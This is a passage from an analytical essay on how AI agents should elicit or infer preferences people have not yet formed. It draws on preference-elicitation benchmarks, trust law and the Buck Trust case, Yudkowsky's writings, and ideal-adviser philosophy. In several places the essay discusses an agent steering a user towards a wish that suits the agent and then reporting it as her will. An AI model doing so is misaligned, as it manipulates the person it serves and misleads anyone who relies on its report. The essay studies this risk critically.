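Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, have turned the theory into COPREF, a model of how a person's preferences develop in conversation with an AI agent. They object that most tests of such agents use an "expert user", a simulated person who can answer any question about what they want. An agent does best with an expert user by asking as many questions as possible, but a real person would find this tiring and often could not answer.

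In COPREF, each user has a preference state, which is the set of features they have formed a preference about so far. The set starts small. After each message from the agent, it gains any feature the message has helped the user understand, and it never loses one. When the agent finally makes its proposals, the user judges them only by the features in the set. Saracay and colleagues give the example of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, which determines what ground a walker can safely cross. A beginner who has never heard of it can't say what depth she wants or recognise the right boots when the agent shows them to her.

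The agent's task depends on the kind of feature. COPREF borrows three kinds from work on the economics of information by Phillip Nelson in 1970 and by Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs first | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Price, size | Ask, show examples or explain |
| Experience | Real options to react to | Whether a film builds up slowly | Show examples |
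| Credence | Technical knowledge | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain |

Ruth's agent can ask whether she wants help in the mornings or the evenings. It would have to show her some real care plans before she could say how much company she wants in a day, and explain compound interest before she could say whether she minds borrowing against the house. Her preference about having a night carer in the next room is harder to classify. It depends on experience, but in COPREF a single example is enough to settle an experience feature, and a description of someone else's night carer may give Ruth little idea of how she would sleep.

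Saracay and colleagues tested the model on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, they saw a question about one feature, such as the neckline or the material. They could answer it, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then saw the question again. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44 per cent wanted examples for some features and explanations for others. Examples led to an answer in 85 per cent of the cases where people asked for them, and explanations in 75 per cent. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent cannot work from a fixed list of what needs explaining.

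The study counted any written preference as success, so a participant who looked at four necklines and typed "the second one, I suppose" would have counted as much as one who discovered a lasting dislike of polo necks. Everyone who asked for help also got it, so we can't tell from the figures how many would have written something if the researchers had just asked again. The results do show that, even when the subject is sweaters, people often want help before they answer.

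To see whether AI agents give this kind of help, Saracay and colleagues built COSHOP, a benchmark with 300 simulated users shopping for clothes, films or books. Each user is based on a real customer, and the target is an item the customer bought or rated highly. The simulated user begins with slightly too few preferences for a language model to find the item by searching. The agent has five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the user picks the target, so it must both find the item and teach the user enough to recognise it.

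Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when given all of a user's preferences at the start, but 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. None of the five models passed 56 per cent in any of the three shops, and the best result for books was 20 per cent. Part of the drop comes from having to hold a conversation, since GPT-5.2 scored only 57 per cent even when questions could bring out every preference. Its score fell to 27.7 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations.

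The agents' instructions included a summary of the three kinds of feature, but none of the models explained technical features unprompted. They asked questions and showed items, often describing the items only by features the user had already mentioned. In about a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already clearly said. When the researchers replaced one model's item descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also makes some mistakes, since its program for identifying which feature a question was about was right only 74 per cent of the time.

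One result from COSHOP gives a reason to teach users instead of just getting better at guessing what they want. When the researchers gave the simulated users complete descriptions of the five recommended items and their own full set of preferences, the users picked the target more often than the agent had ranked it first. This suggests that an informed user is a better judge than the agent, at least when there is a right answer.

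### Training an agent to bring out wishes

A language model can also be trained to help in this way. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with a person who asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" but cannot say which tone. They find one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realise that they want something restrained that still reveals a good deal about them.

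Their simulated users have a tree of wishes. At the root is something broad, such as a poem with an animal in it. A branch narrows the animal to a pet, and further branches make the pet a cat or set the poem indoors. The user starts out knowing only the broad wishes and can talk only about those they have discovered. If I_t is the set of wishes discovered by turn t, R(I_t) the undiscovered wishes directly below them on the tree, and r_t the agent's message, then

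$$I_{t+1}=I_t\cup\{\,i\in R(I_t):\varphi(r_t,i)=1\,\}.$$

The function φ equals 1 when the message asks about the wish directly or contains something that satisfies it. A draft about a dog can make the user realise that they want a pet, and only then can they discover that they want a cat. An option that resembles a wish without matching it also helps, by adding to a running score. Once the score passes a random threshold, the user becomes vaguely aware of the wish and later fully aware. This allows for people who work out what they want after seeing several unsuitable options.

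Under these rules, an open question such as "What type of pet?" achieves nothing, because the user hasn't thought of a cat and the question doesn't mention one. "Would you like a cat?" works because it names the option.

During training, the agent earns one point for each new wish it discovers and loses up to one point for a message that is too long, so a long message that brings out nothing scores below zero. Kim, Lee and colleagues built the trees by taking finished stories, articles and drawings, having a language model list everything each one satisfied, and making the list more and more general. They then trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, on the conversations that scored best.

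The trained models generally brought out more wishes with fewer words. In creative writing, a version of Qwen that had only been told to support discovery scored 39.0 for discovered wishes. The fully trained version scored 45.2, and its conversations were about a third shorter. In technical writing, the trained Llama did no better than the untrained model. Even the best final texts satisfied fewer than 40 per cent of the specific wishes the researchers counted.

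Telling models to help users discover what they wanted mostly helped Qwen, which responded by offering concrete options, but it made Llama worse. Llama's score fell from 49.1 to 43.6 for technical writing and from 45.6 to 40.0 for drawing. It had mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. An earlier model, which other researchers had trained to ask such questions, also did worse than plain Llama on all three tasks. The simulation partly guarantees this result, since its users cannot put an undiscovered wish into words. The result shows how readily a model resorts to questions when asked to be helpful, but not how often real people would have been unable to answer them.

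Kim, Lee and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84 per cent rated the conversation 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the plain model and 72 per cent for the version that had only been told to support discovery. If the groups were the same size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the differences are small. The instruction helped Qwen with simulated users but seems, if anything, to have made real people less satisfied. Some said Qwen "wasted time" before starting on the task, although others found that its options gave them ideas.

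### Wishes that appear on sight

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that shop and book travel, uses the term "triggered preference" for a wish of this kind, which the user forms only when the agent mentions something relevant. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them as soon as the agent describes a shoe that has them, but no direct question would have elicited this preference. The benchmark also includes wishes that the user forgot to mention, that are flexible, or that the agent can't fulfil and has to negotiate about. The best of five models satisfied everything the user wanted less than 30 per cent of the time. All the models had most trouble with triggered preferences and impossible ones. Instructing them to reason about their uncertainty before each step did not help.

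Simulated users form preferences by a rule that a programmer wrote. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked 12 real people where their preferences had come from. The participants used a program that generates small applications on request, for example to plan a trip or learn about a subject. The program marked some of its design decisions on the screen with a question mark, a choice of alternatives or a blank space. Participants responded to 139 of the 330 marks they saw. They also rated 169 preferences, and said that 63 per cent of these had first occurred to them when they saw the mark. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the application as it was if they "hadn't seen the alternatives".

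These are people's own reports of what they were thinking a few minutes earlier, and a preference that feels new may be an old one they had forgotten. The same remark also raises a doubt about the benefit, because a person who would have been satisfied without seeing the alternatives now has a new wish as well as a better application.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that this kind of help can lead to better results. In the study, 400 people described the social media feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them, asking what the feed was for, suggesting directions, giving examples and raising awkward cases, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed. The others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Everyone then compared two feeds of real posts, one based on their earlier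 description and one on their later description. Among those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the new feed, 29 per cent preferred the old one and 23 per cent had no preference. Opinion in the other group was almost evenly split, so instructions and a chance to revise were evidently not enough to produce a better feed.

Popowski and colleagues compare their method to the reference interview, in which a librarian treats a reader's first request as provisional and works out with them what they are looking for. Librarians have long done this, and readers do not usually complain that the librarian has attributed to them a request they did not have. But a reader with an essay to write can find out whether the book was useful, whereas Ruth cannot check in this way whether she now wants the right amount of privacy.

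### When nothing is hidden

All three sets of simulated users have their answers before the conversation begins. In COSHOP, the answer is an item that a real customer bought or liked. In DiscoverLLM, it is a tree of wishes that a language model extracted from a finished piece of work. *ACCORD* writes each triggered preference into the simulated user's instructions and tells it to keep quiet until the agent mentions the subject. These designs change when the user can give an answer, but they still assume that there is one. In the terms of Gregory and his co-authors, the agents are still archaeologists, with better tools for uncovering what is already there.

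Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they model "discovery rather than construction", so the agent can only bring out what the user was already inclined to want. They add that the agent would have more influence over the wishes of people who really start with none. They found a genuine change of mind in only four of the 75 human conversations, which supports their assumption that wishes, once formed, tend to last. But the conversations took about a quarter of an hour and concerned a poem or a short piece of prose, so we can't learn much from them about whether Ruth would still want a night carer in March.

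The assumption removes the danger that matters most to Ruth, which is that the agent might give her a wish instead of uncovering one. If an agent in COSHOP oversells the wrong item, its score falls, because the benchmark has a right item. In DiscoverLLM, the agent gains nothing by talking someone into a wish that isn't on their tree. But nobody can see a real person's tree. If the agent counted Ruth's new and specific wishes as progress, a wish it had given her would look the same as one it had uncovered. Some participants in the DiscoverLLM study said that the model had "anticipated" their thoughts. They may be right, but people who had just adopted a good suggestion might say the same.

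Suppose two agents help Ruth in separate scenarios, both starting with her as she is today. One takes her to visit the friends who are thinking of sharing a house, and she comes home wanting company. The other shows her how a neighbour manages with a carer, and she decides she wants to stay put and sleep soundly. Both agents told her the truth, and both answers follow from things she cares about. If she already had a hidden preference, at least one agent has led her away from it. If she had none, neither agent made a mistake, but each partly formed the wish it was supposed to carry out.

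Slovic writes that the philosopher Douglas MacLean found this problem in medicine in 1991. Doctors had been moving from deciding for their patients to shared decision-making, in which the doctor supplies expert information and the patient decides. This respects the patient's autonomy and protects the doctor from the charge of imposing a treatment. MacLean argued that this defence fails if patients form their preferences while the doctor is informing them, describing the options and asking for a reply. The doctor is then helping to form the preference, and should do so consciously but without dominating the patient. MacLean thought this would take a longer and more interactive conversation, but gave no simple rule for conducting it.

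Saying nothing would not solve the problem, because Ruth will still form a view from something, such as a brochure, a television programme or a neighbour's recent fall. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that researchers and counsellors who try to elicit people's values need to understand what shapes such views, and so do advertisers and politicians who hope to manipulate them. Since some influence is unavoidable, the agent needs a way to distinguish helping Ruth form a preference from steering her towards one that suits the agent.

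### Telling help from steering

A natural first rule is to present the options evenly. If the agent describes the night carer, it should also describe the alarm and the friends' house in similar detail, including the drawbacks of each. This prevents the most obvious abuses, but somebody has to decide what counts as even. For example, two of the three options in a list of a carer, a care home and a shared house involve paid staff, though the list seems fair at first. Equal space can also mislead when one option is much worse than the others. The agent may present the options unevenly without meaning to, by leaving out ones it has never considered or by offering several that are much alike. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that their models' suggestions lacked variety even when the aim was to explore, and some participants called them "a bit standardised".

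Even a fully open procedure does not settle what the answer should be. Slovic describes an experiment he ran with Tversky and Shmuel Sattath on two road safety programmes. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 per cent would choose the programme that saved more lives. Neither method deceives people or hides what is at stake. An agent that wanted Ruth to spend less on safety could use the second method, which tends to produce that answer, and still describe the options evenly.

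Another possible test is whether Ruth can go back. A helpful agent would let her try a carer for a fortnight before she signs for a year, and would show her a rough plan that she feels free to cross out. In the interface research by Kim, Xia and colleagues, people found unfinished sketches easier to reject than polished screens. One said of a finished design, "having already seen it, my thinking converged on it". The test is therefore limited, because a person who is free to reverse a choice may never do so if the first draft has narrowed her idea of what is possible. An irreversible change also isn't always a sign of steering. Ruth can't unlearn how a £100,000 loan grows to £321,000, but she is better off for understanding it.

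The agent could instead ask Ruth later whether she is glad of the result. Popowski and colleagues did something like this when they let people compare the feeds, and the comparison gave some evidence because participants could see both. Ruth, however, will live in only one house at a time. She may sincerely approve of the result whether she settles into a routine with a carer or moves in with her friends. An agent that was very good at changing what people want would therefore pass this test every time. The problem is worse if living there changes Ruth's values, because she would then judge the result by values she didn't hold when she asked for help.

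Ruth's later approval means more if she knows how the agent influenced her. According to Fischhoff and colleagues, people are more likely to learn what they want when they understand what is shaping their conclusions. The agent could tell her, "I showed you the carer first, and people often prefer what they see first. Would you like to start again with your friends' house?" If she hears this and keeps to her answer, it is more likely to be her own. But the agent can disclose only the influences it can identify, and a language model may not be able to identify why it put the carer first.

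It also helps if the agent does not stand to gain from Ruth's choice, for example through a commission on carers. A disinterested adviser can still dominate her, as a doctor with firm opinions and no financial interest may dominate a patient. People with a stake can also be good helpers. Ruth's daughter would sleep better with a carer in the house, but she may also be the only person who remembers how unhappy Ruth was the last time Ruth shared a kitchen.

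Training can give an AI agent a stake in the outcome, even if nobody pays it a commission. DiscoverLLM rewards the agent for each wish the user discovers, so the agent earns more reward when people become more specific, whatever the subject. This is sensible for someone writing a poem, who eventually needs to settle on a subject. It could harm Ruth if the most honest answer for now is that she doesn't know, because an agent trained this way would have learned to keep offering her options until she chose one.

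The agent can learn more by comparing the answers a person reaches with different kinds of help. Suppose Ruth talks to her daughter, a nurse and the agent about her nights, and each starts from different examples. If she reaches the same conclusion every time, it probably comes more from her own values than from any one helper. This is not proof, because she may be repeating what she said the first time. If her conclusions differ, the agent should tell her so before it acts on the latest one, and try to arrange her care in a way that leaves the choice open.

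## The view that the agent should work out what the person would have said

Helping Ruth form an answer may also change it. An agent that doesn't ask her avoids that risk. It uses what it knows of her life and values to predict what she would say if asked, then acts on that prediction. This spares her the questions, and it still works when she cannot reply, such as when she is unconscious in hospital and her friends need to know by Friday whether she wants the room.

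The agent is then predicting what Ruth would have said about the case if someone had put it to her. She need not already have a preference about shared houses. H. L. A. Hart's legislators had never decided about toy motor-cars, but a clerk who had worked with them for years might have known how they would decide.

### Aristotle's absent legislator

Aristotle uses this idea in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to explain equity, the kind of fairness that corrects the law. He argues that laws have to be general, but that on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. Legislators know this and provide for the usual case, which is no mistake, because practical affairs are irregular by nature. When the general words do not fit a case, Aristotle says we should decide it as the legislator would if he were present, and as he would have written into the law if he had foreseen it. He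 compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

He adds that an equitable person tends to take less than his share, even when the law is on his side. Ruth's agent could use this as a check on itself. If its reconstruction of her wishes would earn its company a commission, it should look at the evidence again.

### The settlor's probable intention

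Trust law puts Aristotle's advice into practice. A settlor gives property to trustees, who must use it for the purposes she has chosen, often for decades after her death, when nobody can ask her what she wants. The Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances*, a section of the US state's trust code, lets a court change a trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, the change will further the trust's purposes. As far as practicable, the court must make the change "in accordance with the settlor's probable intention". A court might, for example, raise the payments to a grandson who has become too ill to work.

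An older doctrine called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", applies to charitable gifts. According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987), it usually requires that the donor's particular purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and that she also had a more general wish to give to charity. The court then redirects the money to something within that general wish. *Nearby Areas Seek to Share Riches*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times report on the trial that made the doctrine briefly famous, gives the example of a bequest to help pioneers in covered wagons, which might go to modern travellers.

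### Mrs Buck's oil shares

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975. Her will set up a trust for the needy of Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county", which was one of the richest in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that served five counties around the Bay, was to distribute the money.

Most of it was in shares of a small oil company. According to Dale, the tax authorities allowed a deduction of about $11.7 million for her 69,156 shares, or roughly $170 each. In 1979 Shell bought them for $3,665 each, or $253 million in total, and by early 1987 the trust had about $450 million. In a business-school case study, *The San Francisco Foundation*, Augsburger, Chang and Meehan (1998) put the bequest at only $7.6 million when she died. That is about $110 a share, within their trading range at the time, so the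 two starting figures probably come from valuing the same shares in different ways.

In January 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend part of the income in the other four counties. It argued that Buck was a charitable woman who would probably have spread the money around the Bay if she had known how much there would be. John Simon, a law professor at Yale, supported this by pointing out that most foundations keep some proportion between the size of a fund and the area it serves. Buck's gift would have fit that pattern at the size she expected, but not at its actual size, and Simon asked whether she would have wanted to be the one exception. He argued from what donors usually want, much as a default rule uses shared norms to fill a gap.

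Marin County and the state's Attorney General opposed the petition. So did John Elliott Cook, Buck's neighbour and lawyer, who had drafted her will. Between 1961 and 1973 she signed five wills, and each confined the money to Marin. Cook found a note in which she complained that one of his drafts "isn't as specific as I think it should be for Marin County only". He recalled that she and her husband thought of the shares as their "crown jewel", worth far more than the market price, and had told him not to sell. If he was right, she knew more about her wealth than the foundation supposed.

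The foundation withdrew its petition in July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, and asked to resign as trustee. Other parties continued the case, and on 15 August Judge Homer Thompson refused to change the trust's terms. He found that Buck had meant the trust for Marin "irrespective of its value", and nobody appealed. The trust paid over $12 million in lawyers' fees, which was more than the tax authorities' valuation of all her shares.

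The judge's finding supports Cook's prediction, but the ruling did not depend on that finding. As Dale explains, nobody seriously claimed that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, so the court had to decide whether it was "impracticable". The foundation's own director had written in January 1983 that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would continue to do so for at least five years. If the legal test had been only Buck's probable intention, the foundation would have had a better chance, though the five wills would still have counted heavily against it.

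The evidence that Buck cared about Marin was strong, but her wills and her note do not show her comparing a fortune of $253 million with the needs of the poor in Oakland. Each side assumed she would have agreed with it. The foundation, which served five counties, predicted that she would have chosen all five, while Marin's officials predicted that she would have chosen Marin. The foundation's own later history, San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, explains the petition by pressure from community groups outside Marin and by the foundation's wish to send money where need was greatest. Those may be good reasons, but they are the foundation's and are not evidence of what Buck would have chosen.

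Both sides might also have asked sooner whether they needed the prediction. The will required the trustees to spend the money in Marin but did not say that only Marin's residents could benefit. Some officials favoured a world centre for Alzheimer's research, which could have stood in Marin and helped people everywhere. With such a plan, the trustees would not have needed to know which of the two accounts of Mrs Buck was correct.

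Dale suggests that future donors could prevent such disputes by adding a sentence saying that the restriction holds whatever the estate is worth, or, more briefly, "I really mean it!" Such a sentence would have settled the question of value, but a different surprise, such as Marin merging with a neighbouring county, would have started the argument again.

Ruth may also want to know in advance how freely her agent will interpret her. The foundation's rules allowed its committee to change a donor's purposes by a unanimous vote. Cook testified that he had never heard of this power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had known about it. The committee never reached a unanimous vote, so the matter went to court.

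### Wishes and the judgement behind them

Trustees fill an occasional gap in a document, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that almost every wish leaves most of what the person wants unstated. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless machine that makes a chosen outcome more likely by resetting time whenever something else happens. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body far from the centre, which meets the condition you set.

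If you forbid explosions, she might fall from a window and break her neck. You could forbid that too, but you would have to keep adding conditions endlessly, because you also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and the rescuers. A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so you would never think to rule it out. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless whatever grants it shares all the standards you would use to judge the result. Then you need only say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for."

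In a note added in May 2024, he objects to reading the essay as a claim that advanced AI would fail to understand or predict human values. He says it is about how much information it takes to specify those values, and so how much a designer must get into a system to give it the right goals. In Ruth's case, a capable agent may predict very well that she would hate to find her garden paved over, but this protects the garden only if the agent acts on the prediction.

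The essay also assumes that a person has a settled judgement about cases they have never considered, which Hart would dispute. Yudkowsky asks whether you would trade your mother's life for a convicted murderer's, or for every copy of a piece by Bach. Most readers have never considered such trades, but he says that a finite description, however long, would cover all the judgements you would make. Perhaps it would, if we also specified the circumstances in which you made them. But a person might judge the Bach trade differently at a concert and at a hospital bedside, and the essay does not specify which judgement the agent should use.

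### Extrapolating a wish

Yudkowsky (2004) had already tried to say which judgement should count. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls choosing box A Fred's decision and choosing box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. This better-informed Fred differs so little from the real one that we say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that we have imagined him.

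Yudkowsky then proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humankind as a whole, extrapolated in four ways. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The third change excludes desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, when he actually hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the fourth change because people form their values among others, and a Fred extrapolated alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

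Ruth's agent could ignore the word "coherent", which refers to agreement between many people, and apply the four changes to Ruth alone. She would know that the friends' spare room is on the ground floor, and she could think through twenty years of interest without tiring. She would be less afraid of being a burden, as she has often wished to be, and she would have talked the matter over with her friends and her daughter for as long as it took.

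Yudkowsky names three quantities that limit such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. The spread is large if the agent finds that Ruth would accept the room in half of the ways her thinking might develop and refuse it in the other half. Muddle is self-contradiction. Ruth is muddled if she would long for her own kitchen after moving in but resent missing the company if she stayed. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Ruth as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree with it, at a medium distance she would need a good deal of education and argument first, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

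When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or carries out a controlled shutdown. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, it should leave options open and wait for those decisions. Yudkowsky also suggested that an uncertain or distant extrapolation should count for more as a warning than as an instruction. If a wiser Ruth would probably be appalled by the sale of her house, the agent should hesitate to sell, even if it cannot follow her reasons. It would need much better evidence to sell on the grounds that a wiser Ruth would probably be pleased.

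None of this is a working procedure, since Yudkowsky calls the three quantities ad hoc and gives no way to measure them. Later in the essay he moves the rules about how much weight to give an extrapolation out of the core design, because he no longer wants to build them in from the start. Still, even in this very ambitious version of the view, the agent at some point stops predicting and goes back to people.

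### What developers tell their models

Companies that train AI agents already ask them to handle cases that nobody foresaw. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, partly so that Claude can find the best action "in situations that such rules might fail to anticipate".

*Our approach to the Model Spec* introduces OpenAI's rules for its own models. When an instruction leaves things out, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Controlling side effects protects Ruth even if the agent guesses wrongly. Such an agent could draft a warm reply to her friends, but it would be much more cautious about putting her house on the market.

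Predicting what someone would have said is difficult even in ordinary cases. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a business that uses Claude to answer customers' questions about one software product. A customer asks for help with unrelated code, which the business's instructions do not cover. Under the constitution, Claude can typically help, because the business would probably want it to. Mowshowitz presumes that the business would want to limit such use. These predictions about an imaginary business rest on the same few facts, yet they differ. A real business could settle the question with one line in its instructions, because it knows what it is willing to pay for.

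### Whether the better-informed Ruth is still Ruth

Philosophers have studied imagined advisers like the wiser Ruth for decades, usually to explain what is good for a person. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. These are called full-information or ideal-adviser accounts. An agent that predicts what an informed Ruth would say relies on the same kind of imagined adviser.

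In 1994 David Sobel argued that such an adviser may be impossible. To compare two lives properly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, but having some experiences rules out having others. Someone who has sampled many ways of life cannot know what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never learned what else society offers. Sobel did not think we could rely on an adviser who forgot each life before starting the next and remembered them all at the end. Ruth's adviser would have to know what the shared house is like for someone who has come to depend on company at breakfast, and what her own house is like for someone who has never had that company.

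Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that, even if such an adviser were possible, the real person might have no reason to listen to her. What we make of information depends on our temperament and concerns. If Ruth is a private woman who cannot vividly imagine enjoying a crowded kitchen, an adviser who can imagine it perfectly must have a different temperament. The adviser's enthusiasm for the shared house may come from that difference, and Ruth could fairly question whether it is relevant to her. Yudkowsky raises the same doubt with the example of Fred, a man from an isolated tribe whom he imagines educating for years. He asks whether today's Fred would recognise the people he might become.

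One reply, found in Railton's account, is that the adviser says what she would want for Ruth as Ruth is now, which may differ from what she would want for herself. An adviser who has learned to love crowded kitchens can still see that Ruth would hide in her room. This keeps the adviser from passing on her own tastes, but she still has to weigh Ruth's privacy against Ruth's loneliness, and Rosati's question about the adviser's authority applies to that weighing too.

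A more modest reply is to give the imagined Ruth fewer facts. She needs to know the size of the room, the rent, who cooks and what happens if one of the friends dies, but she doesn't need to have lived every possible life. This Ruth is as close to the real Ruth as the Fred who knows about box B is to the real Fred. Yudkowsky recommends similar restraint between people, and thinks we should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

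This reply covers most of what Ruth could learn in an afternoon, but not what she could learn only by living in the house for a year, which may matter more than the rent. It also weakens the case for not asking, because the modest test is whether Ruth would agree if someone explained the facts to her. While she is well enough to listen, the agent can explain them and ask whether she agrees.

### How, when and by whom

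The agent also has to imagine the facts being presented in a particular way, and the person's response may depend on which way it chooses. J. David Velleman made this objection to Brandt in 1988. Brandt needed a neutral way of presenting the facts, and Velleman argued that there isn't one, since the same facts can be represented in different words, images or orders. For example, "a stranger would sleep in the next room" and "someone would hear you if you fell" may describe the same carer, and Ruth might refuse the first and accept the second.

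Her answer could also depend on when the agent imagines asking. Aristotle doesn't separate what the legislator would say if he were present today from what he would have put into the law if he had known, but the two may differ. Suppose Ruth gave her instruction in spring, when she was dreading the care home, and the invitation comes in autumn, after a lonely summer. In spring she might have refused to share a house with anyone, but by autumn she might accept. The agent has to choose between her spring answer and the one she would give now, as the person who will live with the result.

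What a person would have said also depends on who asks. Ruth might say yes to her friends because she would hate to disappoint them, and no to her daughter, who would worry about the stairs. Relatives and statistical models often mispredict patients' choices, but even an agent that predicted perfectly would have to know which of these conversations to predict.

A conversation that the agent only imagines is also harder to check. If the agent described the carer unfairly to Ruth herself, she or her daughter could object, but nobody hears what it tells an imagined Ruth. Working out what Ruth would say does not change her mind, but the agent can still steer the result towards whatever it finds convenient and then report it as her will.

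A defender can answer that Ruth should choose the conditions. Yudkowsky's formula requires us to extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". Ruth may have no view about shared houses, but after 74 years she probably knows how she likes to make large decisions. She might say, "Never on the day, and not before I've talked to my daughter." The agent can then leave out every imagined conversation in which she decides on the spot. Her reply may depend on how the agent asks, so the regress remains in principle. But in practice people have long experience of their own hasty decisions, and the agent can ask about those without mentioning the friends.

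### When there is no answer to predict

After the agent has excluded the unfair and hurried conversations, several fair ones may remain, and they may end differently. Let C be the set of fair ways to put the case to Ruth, and let A(c) be the answer she would give in conversation c. Then

$$\text{"Ruth would say yes" is true}\iff A(c)=\text{yes for every }c\in C.$$

This applies David Lewis's 1973 account of the word "would". On his account, "if someone had asked Ruth, she would have said yes" is true only if, among the imagined situations in which someone asks her, she says yes in all those most like the real one. If she says yes in some of these and no in others, it is false that she would have said yes and false that she would have said no. Robert Stalnaker preferred to say that neither statement is true or false. On either account, there is then no fact about which answer she would have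 given for the agent to discover, however much it learns about her. W. V. Quine gave a well-known example of the problem. If the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian?

Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morten Klemme Nielsen found a related fault in medical ethics in 2007. When a patient can't decide, doctors and relatives often apply the standard of substituted judgment, which means trying to choose what the patient would have chosen if competent. Broström and his co-authors point out that the usual wording leaves C unspecified, since it doesn't define how competent to imagine the patient or in what circumstances she is supposed to decide. They argue that the standard gives little or no guidance until someone specifies these conditions.

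Specifying the conditions more tightly until only one conversation remained would always produce an answer. But if the agent has no better reason to imagine the nurse than to imagine the neighbour, that answer comes from the agent's choice of conversation.

A defender of hypothetical answers can reply that this rarely matters. If Ruth would say yes after one fair conversation and no after another, her reasons must be closely balanced, so the agent does her no wrong by picking either answer. In the same way, a friend does you no wrong by bringing tea when you would have been equally happy with coffee.

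The reply is right about many of the choices an agent makes for Ruth, such as whether a carer should come in the morning or the evening. To test it on the shared house, suppose we could score each arrangement by how much Ruth would value it after two equally fair conversations. In the first she visits her friends, and in the second she sees how a neighbour manages with a carer.

| Arrangement | After visiting the friends | After seeing the neighbour | Average |
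|---|---|---|---|
| Carer in the morning | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Carer in the evening | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Move to the friends' house | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Stay in her own house | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

The averages are all the same, and in both choices Ruth's answer depends on the conversation. But neither Ruth would object to the other's choice of carer's hours by more than 0.2, while each would object to the other's choice of house by 5. After each conversation she has strong reasons to prefer one house, but a different house each time. The defender treats the choice of house as if it were like the choice of hours.

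The defender might say that the agent still makes no mistake about the houses, since there is no fact about Ruth's will for it to get wrong. That is true, but then the agent is choosing for her rather than carrying out her will, and it needs some other authority to do so. If she is unconscious and the roof is leaking, her general instruction to look after her affairs may be enough. It is hard to see how that instruction could cover selling her home so that she can move in with people she has not yet visited.

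Ruth is also alive, which makes her case easier than Beryl Buck's. Suppose her friends will hold the room for two months, and waiting that long reduces the value she gets by 1. If she then chooses for herself and gets the arrangement she has come to value at 9, she ends up with 8, whichever arrangement that is. If the agent acts today on its best guess, it may give her the one she would come to value at only 4. While it waits, the agent can still use its prediction, for example by putting off the ten-year care contract, because she would want that in both of the futures it has imagined.

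## The view that open cases should be settled when they arise

The remaining view is that Ruth's agent should wait until her friends have found a house and she can see it. H. L. A. Hart similarly advised lawmakers to leave unforeseen cases for officials to decide when they arise.

On this view, Ruth's wish is an incomplete contract, an agreement that doesn't say what should happen in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long studied such agreements between companies and between employers and staff, and many advise leaving some gaps and agreeing at the start on who may fill them. Ruth's agent would then first ask "Who decides if something comes up?" and leave "Would you live with friends?" for later.

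### Agreeing to take instructions later

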